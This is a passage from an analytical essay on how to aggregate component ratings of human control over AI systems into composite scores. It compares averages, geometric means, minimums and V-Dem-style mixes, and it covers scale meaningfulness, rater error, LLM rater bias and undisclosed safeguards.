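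The rules give very different scores for the 35 deployments. The plain average of the ratings is 0.18. The index averages 0.072, with scores from 0 to 0.125, so every deployment is below the first level. The geometric mean is zero for all 35.

That last result is why Telukunta and colleagues rejected the geometric mean as their main score. They regard it as the strict version of their idea, but it gives a company with some controls the same score as one with none if both lack the same layer. They also considered a harmonic mean with a small constant added to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, but rejected it because the constant is arbitrary and would give a company with no controls a score above zero.

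The first objection to the constant is sound. For the most common set of ratings among the 35 deployments, a constant of 0.01 gives a score of 0.036, while a constant of 0.1 gives 0.215, about six times as much. The second objection is weaker, since an evaluator could subtract the constant at the end.

The index also has weaknesses. All 35 deployments have a zero on at least one layer, so the lowest rating contributes nothing and the score is 0.4 times the average. The index therefore ranks the deployments exactly as a plain average would. Telukunta and colleagues note that the ranking is the same for any weight on the minimum below 1, and that their other conclusions hold for any weight. But their finding that every deployment is below the first level depends on the weight. The best deployment averages about 0.31, so it would reach the first level if the minimum had a weight of 0.2 or less.

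Telukunta and colleagues call the index "non-compensatory", but strong layers can still partly make up for a weak one. A company that scores zero on one layer and is perfect on the other three has an average of 0.75 and an index score of 0.30, which is above the 0.25 threshold for the first level. The description of that level, "Controlled", requires controls on each individual agent, yet a company with no such controls could reach it by doing everything else well.

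### What the mixing weights rest on

Applied to Systems A, B and C, the two kinds of mix give these scores:

| | Average | Product | Minimum | Half average, half product | 0.6 minimum, 0.4 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| System C (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.162 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

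Both mixes rank System B first and System A last. The mix with the product gives B 0.41, although all of B's ratings are 0.6, and it barely separates B from C. The mix with the minimum keeps B at 0.6, so its scores are easier to interpret on the scale of the ratings.

The mix also responds to changes that don't affect the minimum. In the earlier hospital example, where the minimum stayed at 0.4, the mix falls from 0.53 to 0.43. But it keeps part of the average's weakness. Adding seven easy items, each rated 1.0, to System A raises its score from 0.24 to 0.35 with the minimum and from 0.30 to 0.44 with the product.

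All of these scores depend on the mixing weights. V-Dem presents its half-and-half split as a compromise. Telukunta and colleagues argue more fully for putting most of the weight on the minimum. They say the four layers affect one another, so strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. They note that automated deployment lets a company add agents faster than its supervisors can learn to handle them, so an improvement in one layer can make a weakness in another more dangerous. If so, better deployment with unchanged supervision should lower the score, or at least not raise it. But in their worked example, raising the rating for the whole operation to 1.00 raises the score from 0.375 to 0.40.

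Their evidence from real failures is also ambiguous. They studied 62 incidents with AI agents and found that 82 per cent involved more than one layer, which they take as evidence that layers fail together. But they assigned each incident to the earliest layer that would have stopped it if it had worked properly, and for 52 of the 62 this was the control of the individual agent. In those cases one good layer would have been enough, however weak the others were. They also describe an imaginary incident in which an agent mistakes a harmless login for an attack, other agents read the error in shared memory, and the fleet locks thousands of people out of their accounts. They say this could happen only if safeguards in all four layers failed. Such safeguards are parallel barriers, so a strong layer compensates for a weak one.

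A general preference for the minimum doesn't lead to a weight of 0.6 either, since 0.55 or 0.9 would also give the minimum most of the weight. An evaluator can test the figure by looking at the trades it implies, as with the weights in an ordinary average. With four layers, a point on the lowest rating adds seven times as much to the score as a point on any other, because it counts through the minimum as well as the average. If a company rates 0.1 for groups of agents and 1.0 on everything else, it can raise the 0.1 to 0.2 and let its rating for human supervision fall from 1.0 to 0.3 without changing its score of 0.37. An evaluator who wouldn't accept this trade shouldn't use this weight. With ten components, a point on the lowest rating would add 16 times as much as a point on any other, so a weight chosen for four layers doesn't carry over to a longer list.

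An evaluator can also derive the weight from a requirement, such as that no company lacking a whole layer should reach the first level. The minimum then needs a weight of more than two thirds. At 0.7, a company with one zero and three perfect ratings would score 0.225, which is below the first level. V-Dem's equal split meets the same kind of requirement for its 0.5 mark, as would any weight above about 0.43 on the product. Coppedge and colleagues don't give this as their reason for the equal split, but it is a better reason than having no preference.

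V-Dem's exponent of 1.585 is the clearest example of a number with a stated basis, because anyone who disagrees can dispute the anchor point and recalculate. If the mark for electoral democracy were 0.39 instead of 0.5, the exponent would be about 1.17. An AI evaluator could use System C to set a weight in a similar way. Its average is 0.6 and its lowest rating is 0.3, so someone who thinks it deserves 0.45 would give the minimum a weight of 0.5.

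System A is the harder test. Someone unsure whether contestability is necessary might think System A is equally likely to deserve 0 or 0.6, and so use a mix to report the expected score of 0.30. But 0.30 is wrong on either view, and a reader can't distinguish it from the score the other mix gives a system rated 0.3 on everything. Publishing both halves of the mix avoids this problem. V-Dem (2026) does this by listing the average and the product as separate indices.

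Someone who is sure that contestability is necessary can't use a mix of this kind. As long as the average has any weight, System A scores above zero and can outscore systems whose claimants can appeal. For example, a system rated 0.2 on all three components scores 0.20 on the mix with the minimum, less than System A's 0.24.

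## What the ratings must mean for each rule to work

Most evaluators produce a rating such as 0.6 by choosing the written description that fits, such as "weak" or "fair", and assigning it a number. Every comparison so far has treated these ratings as ordinary numbers, but whether evaluators can add, multiply or compare them depends on what the scale means. Each aggregation rule requires something different of the scale.

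### How relabelling a scale reverses a ranking

Systems A, B and C have only four different ratings. Suppose 0 stands for absent, 0.3 for weak, 0.6 for fair and 0.9 for strong. This is an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no known distances between them. An evaluator could just as reasonably write 0.5 or 0.7 for "fair":

| Number for "fair" | Average, System A | Average, System B | Average, System C | Geometric mean, System B | Geometric mean, System C |
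|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

With 0.5 for "fair", the average ranks System A first and System B last. With 0.7, it ranks B first and A last, although nothing about the systems has changed. The geometric mean always gives System A a 0, but its ranking of B and C also changes. The minimum puts B first, C second and A last in every row, because "weak" always has a lower number than "fair".

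V-Dem's questionnaires have the same problem. Coppedge and colleagues cite a question about violence between civilians during elections, which has five answers ranging from widespread violence to a peaceful vote. They warn that the steps between neighbouring answers need not be equal. Similarly, the written anchors for autonomous cyber weapons rate an unreliable abort channel 0.5, but nothing shows that it lies halfway between no channel and a dependable one.

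Evaluators can make the steps on a rating scale equal by rating something they can count. If the oversight rating is the share of planted errors that staff catch, a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 means staff catch as many extra errors as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Which rules survive a change of scale

The economists Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, call an index meaningful if its rankings don't depend on arbitrary choices of unit, and they studied which indices meet this condition. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, illustrates the problem with Dutch pollution data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth as large, the average rises instead,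 from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls either way, because a new unit multiplies both years' results by the same factor.

The formal results assume that small changes in the data never make the index jump, that it rises when any component improves, and that the trade-off between two components doesn't depend on the others. They are as follows:

- If each component has its own arbitrary zero point and its own arbitrary unit, no index that combines components is meaningful. The only stable ranking uses one component and ignores the rest.
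- If the zero points are arbitrary but all components share a unit, the weighted average is meaningful.
- If each component has a true zero but its own unit, the weighted geometric mean is meaningful, as long as all the values are above zero.
- If the components share both a true zero and a unit, the other power means are meaningful as well.

The minimum doesn't require equal steps between levels, so an evaluator can relabel the levels freely, provided that every component gets the same new labels. But it does require a given rating to be equally bad on every component's scale, because it compares ratings across components directly. Suppose one system's weakest rating is 0.4 for reversibility and another's is 0.5 for contestability. The second system ranks higher, but it would rank lower if a stricter author had written the contestability scale and given the same appeals process 0.3.

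One way to check this is to describe two systems that are excellent except that one has poor reversibility and the other has poor contestability, and ask people which is under less human control. If both weaknesses are rated 0.4 and people consistently choose the first system, the reversibility scale is too generous.

Multiplying ratings makes sense only if a zero means complete absence of what is being rated. The OECD handbook illustrates this with temperatures. One country's temperature rises from 35 to 35.9 degrees Celsius while the hottest country's rises from 39 to 40. The first country's temperature goes up from 89.74 to 89.75 per cent of the hottest country's when both are measured in Celsius, but down from 92.95 to 92.90 per cent in Fahrenheit. Ratios of temperatures are meaningless on both scales because neither zero is an absence of heat.

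Ratings from 1 to 5 have a similar fault. System A might get 5, 5 and 1, with the 1 for its missing appeals process. The geometric mean is 2.9, near the middle of the scale, but it is 0 if the evaluator first subtracts 1 from each rating.

The Token Efficiency Index gives 0 to the worst case in the data, so its 0 doesn't mean complete absence either. Welsch adds that such scales shift whenever new data arrive, so they are unsuitable for tracking changes over time. Fixed end points, such as catching none or all of the planted errors, avoid both problems.

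V-Dem's mix of an average and a product has the strictest requirements for its ratings, because it needs a scale with a true zero and a fixed top. On a scale from 0 to 10, the product of three ratings could reach 1,000 and the average only 10, so the average would barely affect the score.

An evaluator who distrusts all these numbers might return to the pairwise votes that Munda and Nardo recommend, which need only the order within each component. Over several periods, these votes can contradict one another. Welsch gives invented figures for three pollutants over three periods:

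| | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Period 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Period 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise between the first and second periods, and two rise between the second and third. Pollution therefore seems to get worse twice, yet two of the three are lower in the third period than in the first. A regulator who tracked human control by counting how many ratings rose or fell could report a decline every year and still find more control at the end than at the start.

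### What rating errors do to each rule

Even on a good scale, raters make mistakes. Suppose a system like System B truly deserves 0.6 on every component, but each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of the ratings then fall between 0.5 and 0.7. High and low errors partly cancel in the average, while the minimum picks out whichever rating is furthest too low:

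| Number of components | Standard deviation of the average | Expected minimum | Chance that some rating is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.515 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.484 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.446 | 82% |

The last column shows how often a must-pass threshold of 0.5 on every component would fail a system that deserves to pass. If five people independently rate each component and the evaluator averages their ratings before taking the minimum, the chance of wrongly failing such a system drops from 40 to about 4 per cent with three components, and from 82 to 12 per cent with ten.

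Rating errors also make the minimum unfair to systems whose components have similar ratings. System C's lowest rating, 0.3, is far below its others, so errors rarely change which component is weakest, and its expected minimum stays at about 0.30. System B's ratings are even, and its expected minimum falls from 0.60 to 0.515. The expected gap between the two systems is therefore about 0.22, although the true gap is 0.30.

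Independent errors don't raise or lower a plain product on average, but they make it vary widely. For System B, the product's standard deviation is 29 per cent of its value, compared with 10 per cent for the average. With ten components, the figures are 56 and 5 per cent. The geometric mean is much steadier, except near zero, where a small error can change it as drastically as the choice of a number to replace zero.

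Errors in the same direction don't cancel under any rule. Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg (2018), in *Why Choice Matters*, report that researchers in the 1990s found that some well-known democracy ratings partly reflected the rating method as well as the countries. AI raters can have the same fault. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both since replaced by newer models, answer 54 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries. GPT-4o rated about 80 per cent of the countries lower than V-Dem's experts did, and its ratings were 0.28 points lower on average across all countries. Llama 3.1 rated 97 per cent of them higher, by an average of 0.5 points. Both models matched the experts well on countries where the experts agreed with one another and differed most from them where the experts disagreed.

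Averaging Llama's answers to 54 questions would therefore leave its optimistic bias almost intact. Averaging the two models reduced the difference to about 0.1, but only because their biases happened to run in opposite directions, and Weidmann and colleagues point out that nobody knows a model's bias in advance. The three instances of one language model that rated the hypothetical cyber weapon can also share a bias, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people would be.

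### How V-Dem combines experts who disagree

V-Dem usually has about five experts answer each question about a country, without seeing one another's answers. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project turns these answers into one estimate. The model assumes that each expert perceives the true state of affairs with some error:

perception = true value + error

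The expert then compares this perception with their own thresholds. For example, a question on political killings has five levels, from systematic killings to none. Two experts may agree about what happened in a country, but one answers "mostly respected" and the other "somewhat respected" because the second has a higher threshold for "mostly respected". A plain average would treat this difference as a disagreement about the facts.

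The model estimates the true values together with each expert's thresholds and reliability. It gives less weight to experts whose answers track the estimated values poorly. Its output is a continuous scale, so the five levels don't have to be equally far apart.

Estimating thresholds is difficult when most experts rate only one country. If all the experts on a country give it high ratings, the country may be free or the experts may be lenient. V-Dem uses two kinds of overlap to distinguish these cases. About 12 per cent of its experts rate at least one additional country over many years. Experts also rate anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone reads the same facts and needs no special knowledge, so consistent differences in the answers reveal different thresholds. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near the border between two levels, where such differences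 show most clearly.

Experts' thresholds also depend on what they are used to. Experts who had also rated the nineteenth century tended to rate years after 1900 higher than their colleagues did, probably because they were comparing those years with a less free period. AI evaluators who have mostly seen badly controlled systems could become lenient in the same way.

The model gives a range as well as a best estimate, and the range widens when there are few experts or they disagree. If none of a country's experts changes a rating for thirty years, Pemstein and colleagues count those years as one observation, because the experts probably judged the whole period at once. Counting each year separately would make the range too narrow. Similarly, an AI evaluator who copies last month's rating into this month's report hasn't gathered new evidence.

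V-Dem carries this uncertainty into its indices. For many of its intermediate indices, the team draws 600 plausible values for each question, runs a statistical model on each set of values to combine the questions, and keeps six results from each run. This gives 3,600 plausible values of the index, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The Electoral Democracy Index builds on these results and includes their uncertainty.

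V-Dem tells users to treat a difference as real if the published ranges of two estimates don't overlap. Pemstein and colleagues consider this a reasonable rule of thumb, but prefer calculating how often the plausible values show a change. With the rating errors assumed above, System C would score higher than System B about 4 per cent of the time under the minimum and half the time under the average, so a regulator could rely on the minimum's ranking of the two systems but should ignore the average's.

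Where few experts overlap, the model relies mostly on the assumption that they all use the scale in the same way, and Pemstein and colleagues can't rule out that some countries' ratings are not fully comparable. The model also handles each question separately, so it doesn't show that a rating on one component is as bad as the same rating on another. Its estimates have no natural zero; they typically run from −5 to 5, with 0 close to the average for all countries and years. Any product of them therefore depends on how the researchers convert them to a scale from 0 to 1.

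Most AI evaluators have too few raters for such a model, but they can still use the vignettes. If every rater scores the same six invented systems and one rater's scores are always about 0.2 higher than the others', the evaluator can correct for this.

### Safeguards that operators don't disclose

Sometimes there is nothing to rate, because the operator hasn't disclosed whether a safeguard exists or how well it works. Suppose System C's operator keeps quiet about its appeals process, which really deserves 0.3:

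| How the evaluator treats contestability | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true rating | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Rates silence as 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the component out | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Tries every rating from 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.81 | 0 to 0.60 |

The CASE index rates an undisclosed safeguard as 0. Under a product or a minimum, a single such rating makes the whole score 0, so the score reflects the operator's openness more than people's control over the system. Leaving undisclosed safeguards out of the calculation is worse for encouraging openness, because it rewards operators for hiding any safeguard that would lower their score.

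A third option is to estimate the missing rating from similar systems. The OECD handbook recommends using several plausible values for each gap, because a single estimate makes the result look more certain than it is. But both methods depend on undisclosed safeguards being similar to disclosed ones. An operator with an excellent appeals process has good reason to disclose it, so the estimates will probably be too high.

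Until someone asks the operator, the range in the last row is the most honest answer. It can be enough for a decision. System C's minimum can't exceed 0.60 whatever its appeals process is like, so it would fail a threshold of 0.7. If the operator refuses a direct request for the information, a regulator can fairly rate the safeguard 0 and mark it "not disclosed", so readers don't mistake the 0 for proof of absence. Some secrecy is legitimate, since knowing a monitoring system's exact triggers could help an attacker avoid them. In that case, an independent auditor could inspect the safeguard in private and publish only the rating.

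### Checks before publishing a score

A score's designer can test it before anyone relies on it. The simplest test is to set each component to 0 in turn, with the others at 1, and compute the score. If a system with those ratings would pass, the component at 0 is dispensable under that score, which the designer may not have intended.

The next test is to vary the weights. The OECD handbook describes a way to do this when checking how closely an index tracks some other variable: draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, divide the weights by their sum, and repeat the calculation 10,000 times. The same method shows how often each of the three systems would come first:

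| | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| System B | 42% | 71% | 100% |
| System C | 17% | 29% | 0% |

Under a weighted average, none of the three systems ranks first even half the time, so any published ranking of them by that rule would mostly reflect the weights its author chose.

The handbook distinguishes between two kinds of analysis. Uncertainty analysis shows how far the score moves when the designer varies the doubtful choices, such as the components, the treatment of missing data, the scales, the weights and the aggregation rule. Sensitivity analysis shows which of these choices is responsible, by working out how much of the variation would disappear if the designer settled it. A small example uses two rules and three sets of weights:

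| Weights for oversight, reversibility and contestability | System A, average | System A, geometric | System C, average | System C, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

If all six combinations of rule and weights are equally likely, the choice of rule accounts for about 88 per cent of the variance in System A's score and the choice of weights for 6 per cent. The rest comes from the interaction between the two choices, since weights matter for System A only under the average. For System C, the weights account for about 92 per cent and the rule for 8 per cent. So people who disagree about System A should discuss whether contestability is necessary, while those who disagree about System C should discuss how much each component counts.

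A score can pass all these tests and still be wrong, for example because it omits contestability. The handbook warns that robustness doesn't guarantee a sensible index and that the main challenge is to get the underlying theory right.

The designer should also publish the component ratings next to the total. According to a later OECD publication, users often misread composite indices because they can't see how the builders produced them. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, but Finland gets 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan gets 100 and 21. If the designer of a control score publishes the ratings with their margins of error and marks the undisclosed safeguards, a claimant who considers appeals essential can look up that rating and ignore the total.
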